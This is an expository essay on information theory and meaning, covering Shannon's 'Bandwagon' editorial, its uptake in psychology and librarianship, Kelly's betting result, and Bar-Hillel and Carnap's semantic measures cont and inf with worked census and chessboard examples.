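In the noisy channel, for example, the receiver at first gives a probability of 0.5 to each digit the sender might have sent. When she receives a 0, the probability that a 0 was sent rises to 0.99, and the probability that a 1 was sent falls to 0.01. With logarithms to base 2, the two entries in the list are 0.9855 and −5.644. Weighting them by 0.99 and 0.01 and adding them gives 0.919 bits, which is this channel's mutual information per digit in Shannon's theory. So Shannon's quantity is an average of the numbers that Isaac treats as content, and it doesn't show which digit the receiver should now expect.

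Isaac offers the s-vector as an account of what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as in "those clouds mean rain", not the meaning words have by convention. The s-vector for smoke has a large positive entry for fire, others for danger and poor visibility, and perhaps a negative one for a thunderstorm. The entries depend on the environment. Where fires burn all the time, smoke can't make fire any more probable, so it doesn't mean fire.

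These lists behave like meanings in some ways. Dark clouds and low pressure both make rain more likely, so their lists are similar, and one can treat the distance between lists as a degree of synonymy. But the lists don't behave like the meanings of sentences in logic. If someone learns that a die shows a two, the probability of an even number rises from 1/2 to 1, which gives an entry of +1. If she learns that it does not show a two, the probability falls only to 2/5, which gives an entry of about −0.32, so negating an event doesn't reverse its content. The separate lists for two events also don't determine the list for both together. Isaac replies that a theory of meaning does not have to build contents out of parts.

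Isaac's empirical evidence comes from John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who in 2007 counted how often words occur near each other in a large body of text. They represented each word by a list of numbers and tested many kinds of list on tasks such as choosing synonyms in an English examination for foreign students. The best lists used the same logarithmic ratios as Isaac's measure but replaced every negative entry with zero. Lists that kept the negative entries, as Isaac's theory requires, did worst of all. Isaac blames small samples, since many pairs of words are missing from a limited text by accident, which makes their entries very negative. He may well be right, because the advantage of the lists without negative entries grew when the researchers used less text. Still, the evidence supports a modified version of his measure, and it concerns only what words indicate about other words, which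 Isaac himself says is not their full conventional meaning.

Weather reports provide a better test of whether content is latent in Shannon's theory. Suppose the weather station's reports of sun, cloud, rain and snow, which have an entropy of 1.75 bits, are always correct. The staff of a second station draw each report at random with the same probabilities, without observing the weather. Both sources need the same code and channel. But a report of snow from the first station raises the probability of snow from 1/8 to 1, an entry of +3, while the same report from the second leaves it at 1/8, an entry of 0.

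Isaac's lists distinguish the two stations, but only for someone who has the joint probabilities of reports and weather. Shannon's description of a source doesn't include these probabilities, and his coding theorems don't use them. So Isaac has shown that the mathematics can represent a kind of meaning if someone adds probabilities that connect the signals with the world. That seems a good reason to call the content latent in the mathematics, though not in the theory of transmission Shannon built with it.

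The lists also have trouble with falsehood. Smouldering damp grass may produce smoke without fire. Isaac says the smoke's content is still correct, because smoke makes fire more probable in general. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, who defended the same account of content before Isaac, calls their signal a half-truth, because it makes both a mate and a predator more probable. For Isaac, a real mismatch arises only if the underlying probabilities change, so that a signal's content no longer fits the world. A false report of snow from a station that is usually right therefore has the same content as a true one, so distinguishing them requires a further concept.

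### What exactly did Shannon call irrelevant?

Shannon's remark that meaning is "irrelevant to the engineering problem" can support at least three different claims:

- Meaning does not exist for the theory, because its mathematics has no way to represent it.
- Meaning does not affect the theorems, which hold for any messages with the same probabilities.
- Meaning does not matter to the engineer, who can do her job without knowing what the messages mean.

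The 1948 text supports the claim about the engineer. Just before setting meaning aside, Shannon wrote that messages frequently have meaning, in that they are "correlated according to some system with certain physical or conceptual entities". He set meaning aside because a designer cannot know which message someone will choose. That reason also applies to Bar-Hillel's telegram, even though the customer cares most about its meaning.

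Even so, the claim holds only after someone has settled the probabilities and the fidelity criterion, both of which may depend on what the messages mean.

The claim about the theorems is also true, with the same proviso, but the reader learns this from the proofs, not the remark.

Nothing in the passage supports the claim that the mathematics cannot represent meaning, although philosophers have often drawn something like it from Shannon's remark. Lombardi and colleagues come close when they write that meaning and reference are not the kind of thing one can quantify. Isaac's lists are a counterexample, at least if natural meaning counts as meaning. The mathematician Warren Weaver also warned against reading too much into the remark in his introduction to the book edition of Shannon's paper (Weaver 1949). He pointed out that the engineering aspects of communication may be relevant to the semantic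 ones, even if the reverse is not true. For example, the recipient of a badly garbled telegram may not understand it.

### H on Carnap's four criteria

We can now assess H by Carnap's criteria for an explicatum, first as a replacement for "information" and then for a much narrower concept.

| Criterion | "Information" | "Amount of information a source produces" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Poor: H can replace the word in hardly any ordinary sentence | Good: H matches what engineers already expected of such an amount |
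| Exactness | High: a formula in terms of probabilities | The same |
| Fruitfulness | High: the coding theorems and their extensions | The same |
| Simplicity | High: one short formula | The same |

The first column fails on similarity even by Carnap's relaxed standard. People talk about information *about* the trains, or the information *that* a bridge is closed, and a number can't replace either phrase. According to Timpson and Weaver, the number belongs only to the source or the situation of choice, not to the individual message. Lombardi and colleagues disagree and assign each message its own amount, −log p. On their view, a rare message about a bridge gets a higher number than a common one, but the number doesn't specify which bridge or whether it is really closed. For a given alphabet, H is largest for letters typed completely at random, which most people would say contain no information.

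Telegraph engineers already had the narrower notion before 1948. They would presumably have agreed that longer messages carry more information, that a sender whose symbols are all predictable produces none, and that two unrelated senders together produce the sum of what each produces alone. H has all these properties, and it agrees with Hartley's formula when the symbols are equally likely and independent. When some symbols are more common than others, Hartley's formula overestimates how many binary digits the source needs. Hartley's formula is simpler than H, but Carnap ranked simplicity last.

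The verdict depends on the explicandum because, of the four criteria, only similarity compares the exact concept with the vague one. H is equally exact and simple, and supports the same theorems, whichever expression it replaces. Dutilh Novaes and Reck judge fruitfulness by what people can newly find out, so they would probably give the "information" column a lower score for fruitfulness too. Shannon's theorems help someone who wants to know about transmission much more than someone who wants to know what a report means.

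Anybody can rescue a poor explication by redescribing the explicandum until it fits, but Shannon's measure H also passed an independent check. The average number of binary digits per symbol needed to encode a source's output does not depend on how anyone defines information, and the source-coding theorem showed that H gives this number. If the number had turned out to be some other function of the probabilities, H would have been a poor measure of what a source produces, however elegant its derivation.

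Someone who uses H in another field cannot rely on that check. Ecologists apply the same formula to the proportions of species in a community and use the result as an index of diversity. The formula is just as exact there, but the coding theorem is no evidence that it measures diversity well. Ecologists have to decide what they mean by diversity and how closely H matches it.

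## What did Shannon warn against in "The Bandwagon"?

Ecologists were among many scientists who used Shannon's formula in fields where they could not appeal to the coding theorem. The historian Ronald Kline (2004) describes in *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?* how physicists, physiologists, psychologists, linguists, economists and librarians took up the theory in the 1950s. Communications engineers, for whom Shannon had written it, were more sceptical, and they did not apply it successfully to space and computer communications until the late 1960s.

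Enthusiasts made large claims for information theory. The Control Systems Laboratory's *Information Theory in Biology* (1952), written at the University of Illinois, treated the amount of information as almost as basic a concept of natural science as energy. In December 1953, the science writer Francis Bello wrote in *Fortune* that progress in peace and security in war might depend more on applying information theory than on demonstrating Einstein's famous equation. According to *TMI*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, he had read an early draft and asked Bello to rewrite the opening, saying that communication theory was "not in the same league with relativity and quantum mechanics".

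### Weaver's three levels

Most people outside engineering first met the theory through Warren Weaver, who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. He published a popular account in *Scientific American* in July 1949, and a longer one appeared that year in the same book as Shannon's paper. In the longer essay, Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, took communication to include every way in which one mind may affect another, even music and ballet. He sorted its problems into three levels:

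- Technical: how accurately can people transmit the symbols?
- Semantic: how precisely do the symbols convey the intended meaning?
- Effectiveness: how well does the received meaning lead to the desired conduct?

Suppose a weather station telegraphs "heavy snow tonight" to a road crew. If noise turns "snow" into "show", the problem is technical. If the telegram arrives intact but the crew thinks "heavy" means two centimetres, the problem is semantic. If the crew understands the message but doesn't go out to clear the road, the problem is one of effectiveness.

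Weaver accepted that Shannon's theory applied in the first instance only to the technical level, but claimed that it was "at least to a significant degree" also a theory of the other two levels. His strongest reason, which the garbled telegram illustrates, was that any limit on transmission also limits meaning and influence. This is true, but it doesn't help predict what the road crew will do with a report that arrives intact.

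His other reasons were mostly analogies. He expected Shannon's diagram to need only minor additions, such as a "semantic receiver", which would decode each message a second time to suit its audience, and a source of "semantic noise", which would distort meanings in ways the speaker did not intend. He also thought that an audience, like a channel, has a capacity, and that a speaker who exceeds it causes general confusion instead of only wasting the excess.

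Shannon proved his theorem for channels whose errors follow known probabilities. Weaver's view of audiences may match common experience, but to prove anything similar about them, he would have needed a set of possible meanings, their probabilities and a description of how listeners misunderstand them. He supplied none of these. His semantic level was only a suggestion in 1949, though engineers have since tried to fill in parts of it.

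In the same essay, Weaver also warned readers not to confuse information in Shannon's sense with meaning. This warning seems to have had less influence than his claim about levels. Kline found that many researchers who gave the theory a semantic interpretation relied on that claim.

### De Rosa's question

By 1955, even specialists had trouble saying what information theory was. Robert Fano of MIT had already counted four common meanings of the name, including one for miscellaneous philosophical speculation. Shannon's colleague David Slepian attended a London symposium on the subject in 1955, where the programme covered linguistics, hearing, physiology, psychology, automata and machine translation. He reported to Bell Laboratories that the best definition he could find was "the sort of material on this program".

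Many of the specialists in the United States belonged to the Institute of Radio Engineers' Professional Group on Information Theory. Its chairman, Louis de Rosa (1955), wrote *In which fields do we graze?*, asking members whether the group should extend its interests to fields such as management, biology, psychology and linguistics, or concentrate on communication by radio and wire.

De Rosa had heard several answers. Some members feared that a group that left the applications to other specialists would become purely academic and deal only in general mathematics. Others wanted to include psychology and biology, because communication between people runs from brain to brain and an engineer who studies only the wire sees only part of the problem. At the other extreme, some wanted to give up even computers, television and automation. De Rosa did not choose between these views and invited members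 to write in.

### Shannon's answer

Shannon's one-page reply, *The Bandwagon* (1956), began with the theory's popularity, which he attributed partly to its novelty and partly to its connections with fashionable subjects such as computing machines, cybernetics and automation. He thought the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Scientists were applying it to biology, psychology, linguistics, fundamental physics, economics, the theory of organization and many other fields.

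Shannon found the popularity of information theory pleasant but dangerous. He wrote that the theory was "certainly no panacea" even for communication engineers, and he feared that its prosperity would collapse when people noticed that "a few exciting words like information, entropy, redundancy" did not solve all their problems. He gave separate advice to the scientists borrowing the theory and to the engineers and mathematicians developing it.

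Shannon warned researchers in other fields that the theory's basic results were "aimed in a very specific direction", which might not be relevant to psychology, economics or other social sciences. The theory's "hard core" was a branch of mathematics, "a strictly deductive system", and anyone who wanted to apply it elsewhere should first understand both the mathematics and its use in communication. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, and he found some results there "already quite promising". But he wrote that applying them was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and required "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification".

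For example, Shannon wrote that if people act like ideal decoders in some situations, this is "an experimental and not a mathematical fact" that researchers must test in many different situations.

The noisy channel that flips one digit in a hundred illustrates the difference. Suppose that, on average, 999 of every 1,000 digits sent are ones. In 100,000 digits, there will be about 99,900 ones, and noise will turn about 999 of them into zeros. About 99 of the 100 or so real zeros will arrive unchanged. A received 0 is therefore about ten times as likely to be a damaged 1 as a real 0, so an ideal decoder will read it as a 1. This follows from the probabilities alone, but whether a person would also doubt the 0 is a question about human behavior, and many people would probably take it at face value.

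Shannon told his colleagues to keep their house "in first class order". He wrote that information theory had "certainly been sold, if not oversold", so they should now do research instead of explaining it to others, and publish a few excellent papers instead of many half-finished ones.

Shannon did not mention meaning in the editorial. Bar-Hillel and Carnap had complained in 1952 that scientists mistook a statistical measure for a measure of what sentences mean, but Shannon's objection was broader. A psychologist who never confused information with meaning could still be wrong to assume that people behave like channels. His objection would not rule out using the theory to study meaning, if she formed a definite hypothesis and tested it.

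Monoskop's *Information theory* describes the editorial as a call to keep the theory "an engineering problem", a phrase that comes from the 1948 paper and does not appear in the editorial. Monoskop also leaves out the word "experimental" when it quotes the sentence about verification, although Shannon welcomed applications outside engineering on the condition that they were verified experimentally.

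### Wiener's wider theory

Three months later, Norbert Wiener published his own editorial, *What is information theory?* (1956), in the same journal. Wiener was the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He asked the field to return to "the general statistical concept of communication" from which it had started, and he objected to treating the measure of information as more important than all the other concepts of that theory.

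Wiener's wartime work explains some of this. While Shannon was working on secret codes, Wiener was trying to aim anti-aircraft guns, which meant predicting an aircraft's path from imperfect observations. He developed statistical methods for predicting signals and separating them from noise, and a measure of information was only one part of the resulting theory. Someone who sees communication theory this way has little reason to centre it on entropy or limit it to telephones and radio.

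Shannon and Wiener disagreed about the proper scope of information theory, but their complaints overlapped. Shannon thought other scientists expected too much of a few words, and Wiener thought his colleagues expected too much of one quantity. Wiener was less careful about meaning, and in his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he had equated the amount of information in a message with its amount of meaning.

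Engineers eventually avoided the dispute by using separate names. According to Kline, by the 1960s they called Wiener's line of work "statistical communication theory" and kept "information theory" for Shannon's. This did not help anyone decide whether entropy was the right quantity to use in psychology.

### Reaction times and the number seven

Psychologists tried the theory more thoroughly than anyone else outside engineering. George Miller, who later became one of its best-known users, wrote that some of his colleagues dropped words like "noise" and "channel capacity" "into surprising contexts" and behaved as though they had a new view of old problems. In his 1961 book, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories similarly suspected that psychologists hoped new terms would clarify old ideas "by a sort of sympathetic magic" (quoted in Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology*, 2016).

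Some psychologists did much better. In 1952 William Hick, at Cambridge, asked people to watch up to ten lamps and press the matching key as soon as one lit up. Their reaction times rose roughly with the logarithm of n + 1, where n was the number of lamps, so going from one lamp to three added about as much time as going from three to seven. Hick concluded that people gain information at a steady rate of about five bits a second.

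The logarithm by itself is weak evidence that people work like channels. According to *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, a critique of such experiments, psychologists in each application want a function of probability that adds up over independent events, which only a logarithm does. A better test is to keep the number of lamps the same and make some light up more often than others, which lowers the entropy. Ray Hyman did this in 1953, and average reaction times fell as the theory predicted. His result could have contradicted the theory, so it was the kind of test Shannon asked for three years later.

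Later tests fit the theory less well. In 1959 J. A. Leonard replaced the lamps with vibrations under the fingertips, and people responded by pressing with the finger that felt the vibration. Reaction times were about the same with eight possible fingers as with two, although the uncertainty had risen from one bit to three. Entropy doesn't depend on how messages are matched to signals, but people respond much faster when the signal itself indicates the response.

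Miller's 1956 article "The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two" contains both a success and a failure. In one experiment he reviewed, listeners tried to identify tones of different pitch. They made almost no mistakes with two or three tones but many with larger sets. The mutual information between the tone played and the tone named levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is what a listener would achieve by identifying about six tones perfectly. Mutual information was the right tool because it allows for errors and gives one number for sets of different sizes.

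Miller then considered how many items people can repeat immediately after hearing them. They could repeat about nine binary digits, which is nine bits, and about five short words drawn from a list of a thousand, which is nearly 50 bits. If memory held a fixed number of bits, they would have remembered far fewer words. Miller concluded that the limit applies to "chunks", the familiar units into which a person groups what she hears. What counts as a chunk depends on what she already knows, so the statistics of the list cannot determine it.

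In 2003 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce concluded that little remained of information theory in psychological theory except the word "bit". *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* lists early successes in pattern perception, choice reaction times and data processing, and reports two of Luce's reasons for the decline: psychologists found it hard to measure how uncertain people feel, and to connect uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes are for them. Luce also argued that the theory treats the possible messages as interchangeable items with no structure, whereas tones, lights and words resemble one another in ways that affect how people respond.

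Shannon was therefore right that the theory might not suit psychology, but the experiments were not a mistake. Psychologists learned from them where the comparison with a channel fails, which they could not have found out by borrowing only the vocabulary.

### Libraries

Fano told a conference of documentation specialists in 1956 that the shared word "information" did not make the theory relevant to finding recorded information, even though librarians might seem to have had a better claim on it than psychologists. Kline's study of about a dozen librarians and information scientists mostly supports his view.

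The exceptions were people who used the theory for coding. Calvin Mooers, who had studied at MIT, sold a system in which a machine sorted cards with notches along their edges. The notches represented the subjects of a document. Mooers gave each subject a random code, borrowing the idea from Shannon, so that the codes for several subjects could share the same part of a card. He did not expect entropy to determine what each document was about, and he recognised that somebody still had to decide.

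In 1973 Jack Belzer of the University of Pittsburgh went further. He gave seventy people only a part of each document, such as its abstract or first paragraph, and estimated how well they could predict whether the whole document was relevant. He put the resulting probabilities into the entropy formula and found that abstracts did worse than opening and closing paragraphs. This was a reasonable measure of how useful each part was for predicting relevance, but his experiment did not support his claim that he had measured the amount of meaningful information in the full document.

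In 1981 Pranas Zunde, who had used Shannon's equations to design indexes, wrote that the theory had "made little impact on information science". The editorials of the 1950s probably helped discipline the information theorists, as Slepian recalled, but librarians kept trying for decades to build a general science on Shannon's theory.

### A private wire to the racetrack

John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, found a much better use for mutual information in the same year as Shannon's editorial. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings her the results of contests before the bookmaker hears them. Suppose the two sides in each contest are evenly matched, a winning bet doubles the stake, and noise on the wire reverses one report in a hundred. She has to decide how much of her money to bet each time.

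If she bets everything, her average wealth grows by a factor of 1.98 with each bet, the fastest possible rate. This average is misleading because it comes from a few enormous fortunes, and the first wrong report leaves her with nothing. She has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 bets and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500.

Kelly asked how the gambler could make her wealth grow fastest in the long run. In this case she should bet 98 per cent of it each time, which is the chance that a report is right minus the chance that it is wrong. A right report then multiplies her wealth by 1.98 and a wrong one by 0.02. The base-2 logarithms of these multipliers are the two entries in Isaac's list for the noisy channel. Over many bets they average about 0.919, so her wealth doubles about 0.919 times per bet. The channel's capacity is also 0.919 bits per digit. Kelly proved that,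 at fair odds, the highest rate at which a gambler's wealth can grow always equals the mutual information between the reports and the results.

Kelly gave the quantity a practical significance in an example where nobody encodes anything. Previously, it had such significance only through Shannon's coding theorem. The reports do have to be about the contests. If a clerk made them up, as the staff of the second weather station did, the gambler should bet nothing.

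Shannon had asked for experiments, but Kelly instead proved a new theorem about an idealised gambler, so he did not have to assume that betting resembles telegraphy. Experiments would still be needed to show whether real gamblers bet this way.

Kelly also described a case where the result does not apply, that of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. The same wire earns him an average of 98 cents a week, but its capacity of 0.919 bits no longer measures anything he wants.

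## How did Bar-Hillel and Carnap measure what a sentence says?

In October 1952, four years before Shannon's editorial, MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics published a technical report in which Bar-Hillel and Carnap offered people who wanted to measure meaning an alternative to Shannon's formula. They had read in Shannon that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem, and in Cherry that "semantics lies outside the scope of mathematical information theory". But they complained that "this asceticism is not always adhered to in practice", because people drew conclusions about meaning from assumptions that were not supposed to involve it.

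Carnap and Bar-Hillel openly included meaning in their assumptions. Others had already started work on such a theory. In 1948 the British physicist Donald MacKay had conceived a theory of information broad enough to cover both sending messages and making scientific representations, and in 1949 the French mathematician Jean Ville had presented functions much like some of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory was the first of this kind that anyone worked out in detail.

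### A small language and an ideal receiver

The theory covers only declarative sentences. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this was a minor limitation, because instead of asking how much information some sound waves carry, one can ask how much the sentence "These sound waves have been transmitted" carries. This works less well for a telegram that reads "Do not sell", because the sentence one would measure, "The customer has telegraphed 'Do not sell'", only reports the order.

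They also restricted the theory to very small formal languages. Such a language has a fixed number of names for individuals, a fixed number of simple properties, and the words "not", "and", "or", "if" and "if and only if". It can express that a is young, or that exactly three individuals are young, using a long list of alternatives. It can't express that a is married to b or that a weighs 60 kilograms. At the time, Carnap had worked out the inductive logic they needed only for languages about this simple.

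To explain what they were measuring, Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined an ideal receiver. She has a perfect memory, knows all of logic and mathematics, and immediately draws every consequence of whatever she learns. They compared her to the ideal gases of physics, which are useful in theory although no real gas is ideal. She is only an aid to understanding, and their definitions don't mention her.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory does not cover Weaver's "semantic problem", which is whether the receiver's interpretation matches what the sender meant. They assigned every question about actual senders and receivers to pragmatics, the study of language in use. They hoped an exact account of what a sentence itself says would be the best starting point for a theory of what people get from it.

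### Sixty-four possible villages

Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c. The census records only whether each person is male or female, and young or old. This gives four kinds of person, so the census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. A state-description is a sentence that describes one of these results completely, such as "a is a young man, b is a young woman and c is an old woman".

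Carnap and Bar-Hillel took the content of a sentence to be the possibilities it excludes. "a is female" is true in 32 of the 64 cases and excludes the other 32. "a is male and young, b is female and young" leaves open only what kind of person c is, so it is true in four cases and excludes 60. A state-description excludes 63. The weakest sentence that has any content excludes just one. An example is the denial that a is an old woman, b an old man and c a young man, all at once.

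Hartley had described communication in a similar way in 1928, when he said that the word "apples" eliminates other fruit. But he went on to count symbols. Carnap and Bar-Hillel counted the excluded cases, so their measure doesn't depend on the sentence's length or encoding.

Before settling on this definition, they stated a requirement, as Carnap's method recommends. The information in one sentence should include the information in another exactly when the first logically implies the second. For example, "a is male and young" implies "a is male", so it must carry all the information that "a is male" does. The definition by excluded cases meets the requirement because a stronger sentence excludes every case that a weaker one does, and more.

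Other definitions also meet this requirement. For example, the information in a sentence could be defined as the set of all sentences that follow from it, with or without the logical truths. Carnap and Bar-Hillel considered both versions and rejected them, mainly because using the cases a sentence excludes makes it simpler to define an *amount* of information. Simplicity is the least important of Carnap's four criteria, but it was appropriate to use it here because the rival definitions met the same requirement.

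### Two measures

To measure the amount of content in a sentence, Carnap and Bar-Hillel had to decide how much each state-description it excludes should count. They gave every state-description a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The weight m of any other sentence is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it is true. They interpreted m as logical probability, the probability a sentence has before anyone has any evidence.

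Bar-Hillel and Carnap put several conditions on the weights. A sentence's weight must stay the same if one swaps the names of the inhabitants, one property for another, or a property for its opposite. Sentences that have no property in common must be independent, meaning that the weight of both together is the product of their weights. It follows that "a is male" and "c is old" each have a weight of 1/2 in any census language of this kind.

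The simplest weights that meet these conditions are equal ones, 1/64 for each case in the census. Carnap and Bar-Hillel then defined two measures of the amount of information in a sentence s:

cont(s) = 1 − m(s)

inf(s) = −log2 m(s)

The cont of a sentence is the share of the total weight held by the cases it excludes. Its inf is the number of times one must halve the total weight to reach the weight of the cases it leaves open. The table below gives some values for the census with equal weights.

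| Sentence | Cases excluded | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a is male or b is young" | 16 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| "a is male" | 32 | 1/2 | 1 |
| "a is male and young" | 48 | 3/4 | 2 |
| "a is male and young, b is female and young" | 60 | 15/16 | 4 |
| A state-description | 63 | 63/64 | 6 |

The two measures rank sentences in the same order, since both increase as m decreases. They differ in how the amounts in separate sentences add up.

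### Why one measure was not enough

Suppose the ideal receiver knows nothing about the inhabitants and learns in turn that a is male, that b is female and that c is young. If the 64 cases have equal weights, these facts are independent, so learning one does not change the probability of another. The first sentence excludes 32 of the cases, the second 16 of those remaining and the third 8, so by cont they add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to what she knows. By inf, each sentence adds 1.

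Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought it implausible that a sentence should be worth less just because an unrelated one came first. They therefore added the requirement that the amounts in independent sentences add up, and they set the amount in "a is male" and similar basic sentences at 1. Then n independent basic sentences together must carry an amount of n. Their cont is 1 − (1/2)^n, and solving this for n gives

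n = log2 [1 / (1 − cont)].

Bar-Hillel and Carnap define inf by applying this formula to every sentence. Shannon's requirement that one can break a choice into successive choices had similarly led him to a logarithm.

But adding up the amounts in independent sentences has a drawback. "a is male" and "b is young" are independent, yet both imply "a is male or b is young", so adding their amounts seems to count this shared content twice. On this view, amounts should add up only when two sentences share no content. "a is male" and "a is female or b is male" share none, since no case makes both false. Their conts are 1/2 and 1/4, and together they imply that a and b are both male, which has a cont of 3/4. Their infs are 1 and 0.415, but the inf of both together is 2, which is more than their sum.

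The excess can be much larger. Carnap and Bar-Hillel described a language whose six properties distinguish 64 kinds of individual. They constructed two sentences about the same individual that each leave 32 kinds open, with only one kind in common.

A chessboard, which has 64 squares, gives an equivalent case. Suppose one sentence places the king somewhere in the top half of the board. Another places it either on the top left square or anywhere in the bottom half except the bottom right square. Each sentence leaves 32 squares open, so each has an inf of 1. Together they leave only the top left square open, so the two sentences together have an inf of 6.

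The two chessboard sentences therefore have an inf of 1 each but 6 together. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this plausible on reflection, because the two vague sentences together fix the king's position exactly. Anyone who still wants a measure by which the whole never exceeds the sum of its parts can use cont, which is 1/2 for each sentence and 63/64 for the two together.

The formulas for additional information show most simply how the measures differ. If someone already knows i and then learns j, the weight of the cases still open falls from m(i) to m(i and j), and the added amounts are

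cont: m(i) − m(i and j)

inf: log2 m(i) − log2 m(i and j).

The added cont depends on how much weight is removed, and the added inf depends on what proportion of the remaining weight is removed. A detective with 64 equally likely suspects, exactly one of them guilty, might care about either measure. Each suspect she clears adds 1/64 to cont. Clearing the first adds only 0.023 to inf, but when four suspects are left, clearing the next three adds 0.415, 0.585 and 1 in turn, leaving only the culprit.

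Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that no measure could satisfy all of their intuitive requirements, because the requirements conflict. They thought it best to assume that there were "at least two" informal concepts to make precise, with cont suitable for one and inf for the other. Carnap had resolved Hempel's puzzle about confirmation in the same way, by separating two senses of a word.

This conclusion is slightly less secure than the one about confirmation. Scientists recognisably use "confirms" in both senses, but few people would recognise that they had been using "how much information" in two. The formal work may have created part of the distinction it was supposed to discover. Still, the distinction isn't merely an artefact, because it is ordinary for the detective to ask both how many suspects she has cleared and how close she is to an answer.

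### The weights and experience

Equal weights are easy to work with, but they have the strange consequence that nobody who uses them can learn from experience about cases she has not yet seen. If the receiver learns that a and b are male, the probability that c is male remains 1/2. It would still be 1/2 if a thousand other inhabitants had all turned out to be male.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel therefore thought equal weights suitable only where learning from past cases hardly matters, and called them "unacceptable as a final method" for inductive reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents cont and inf with equal weights, which is the simplest way to explain them but leaves out the problem with learning from past cases.

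They gave special attention to another set of weights, which Carnap had introduced in his book on probability. There are 20 possible results of the census without names, such as "two young men and an old woman". Each result gets a weight of 1/20, which is divided equally among the state-descriptions that fit it. Only one state-description makes all three inhabitants young men, so it gets the whole 1/20. Three fit "two young men and an old woman", depending on who the woman is, so each gets 1/60. If all three inhabitants are of different kinds, six state-descriptions fit, and each gets 1/120.

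These weights give more probability to uniform state-descriptions, so past cases become a guide to new ones. The sentence "a and b are male" is true in 16 of the 64 state-descriptions. With equal weights its probability is 0.25 and its inf is 2. With the new weights its probability is 0.3 and its inf is only 1.737, because b is more likely to be male if a is. If the receiver then learns that c is also male, this adds 0.585 instead of 1.

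The new weights can also raise a sentence's inf. With equal weights, "a is male and young, b is female and young" has a probability of 1/16 and an inf of 4. With the new weights, its probability falls to 1/20 because a and b differ in sex, and its inf rises to about 4.32.

When there is only one property, the new weights give the rule that the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for predicting the next case from past ones. If s of the n individuals examined have the property, the probability that the next one has it is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a receiver has examined ten individuals and learns that an eleventh has the property. The information this adds, measured by inf, is 3.585 if none of the ten had it, 1 if five did, and 0.126 if all ten did.

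In the same example, cont behaves oddly as a measure of news. If all ten individuals had the property, the sentence about the eleventh adds a cont of 0.0076. If five specified individuals had it and the other five did not, the same sentence is more surprising but adds only 0.0002, about a fortieth as much. This is because the description of the mixed group has already excluded 99.96 per cent of the weight, so hardly any is left for the next sentence to exclude.

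The amount of information in a sentence therefore depends on the weights as well as on its meaning. Carnap argued that the weights that favour uniformity are in a certain sense simpler than others of their kind. Anyone who prefers different weights will get different amounts, and it is hard to see what could prove her wrong. An engineer can check Shannon's probabilities by counting how often a source produces each message, but no such count can check how probable "a is male" is before there is any evidence.

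### Shannon's formula with another kind of probability

A scientist may want to estimate how much information an experiment will give her before she knows the result. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's example is a thermometer marked only "warm", "temperate" and "cold". At a place where most past readings were "cold", another "cold" will carry little information and a "warm" will carry a lot. A plain average of the three amounts would be misleading because "warm" is rare there, so she has to weight each amount by the probability of that reading.

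For inf, this weighted average is

−Σ c log2 c,

where c is the probability of each possible result given the evidence so far. Carnap called this probability the degree of confirmation. The formula is the same as the one for Shannon's entropy, but the probabilities are logical instead of statistical.

The difference matters most when there is little evidence. It snows on one day in eight, so the road crew's reports of snow or no snow have an entropy of about 0.54 bits each. In a language whose only property is snow and whose individuals are days, the expected inf of the first report is 1, because snow has a logical probability of 1/2 before anyone has observed the weather.

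After 1,000 reports, 125 of them of snow, the weights that favour uniformity give snow a probability of 126/1,002. The expected inf of the next report is then about 0.55, close to Shannon's figure. With equal weights, the expected inf stays at 1 however many reports arrive. So the semantic measure approaches the statistical one as evidence accumulates, but only if the chosen weights let past reports affect the probability of the next one.

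### How much does a test tell us about Jones?

Carnap and Bar-Hillel also worked out what someone can expect to learn about one thing by observing another. Someone wants to know whether Jones is bright, average or dull, and gives him an intelligence test. On the available evidence, the probabilities of the possible combinations of intelligence and test result are as follows.

| | Above 80% | 60–80% | Below 60% | Total |
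|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Dull | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

If she could observe Jones's intelligence directly, she could expect ¼·2 + ½·1 + ¼·2 = 1.5 units of information by inf. But she sees only his score. If it is above 80 per cent, he is not dull, and he is equally likely to be bright or average. Observing his intelligence would then provide one more unit, so the test has provided half a unit. A score below 60 per cent also provides half a unit. After a score between 60 and 80 per cent, the three probabilities are still 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the test has provided no information about his intelligence.

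The probability of getting a score that is useless in this way is ½, so she can expect ¼·½ + ½·0 + ¼·½ = 0.25 units. Carnap and Bar-Hillel called it "a pretty poor" test. The score has an expected inf of 1.5, the same as a direct observation of Jones's intelligence, but almost all of that is information about the score. The 0.25 units correspond to mutual information, with the test as a noisy channel. The remaining 1.25 correspond to what Shannon had called equivocation, the uncertainty about the input that remains after the output is seen.

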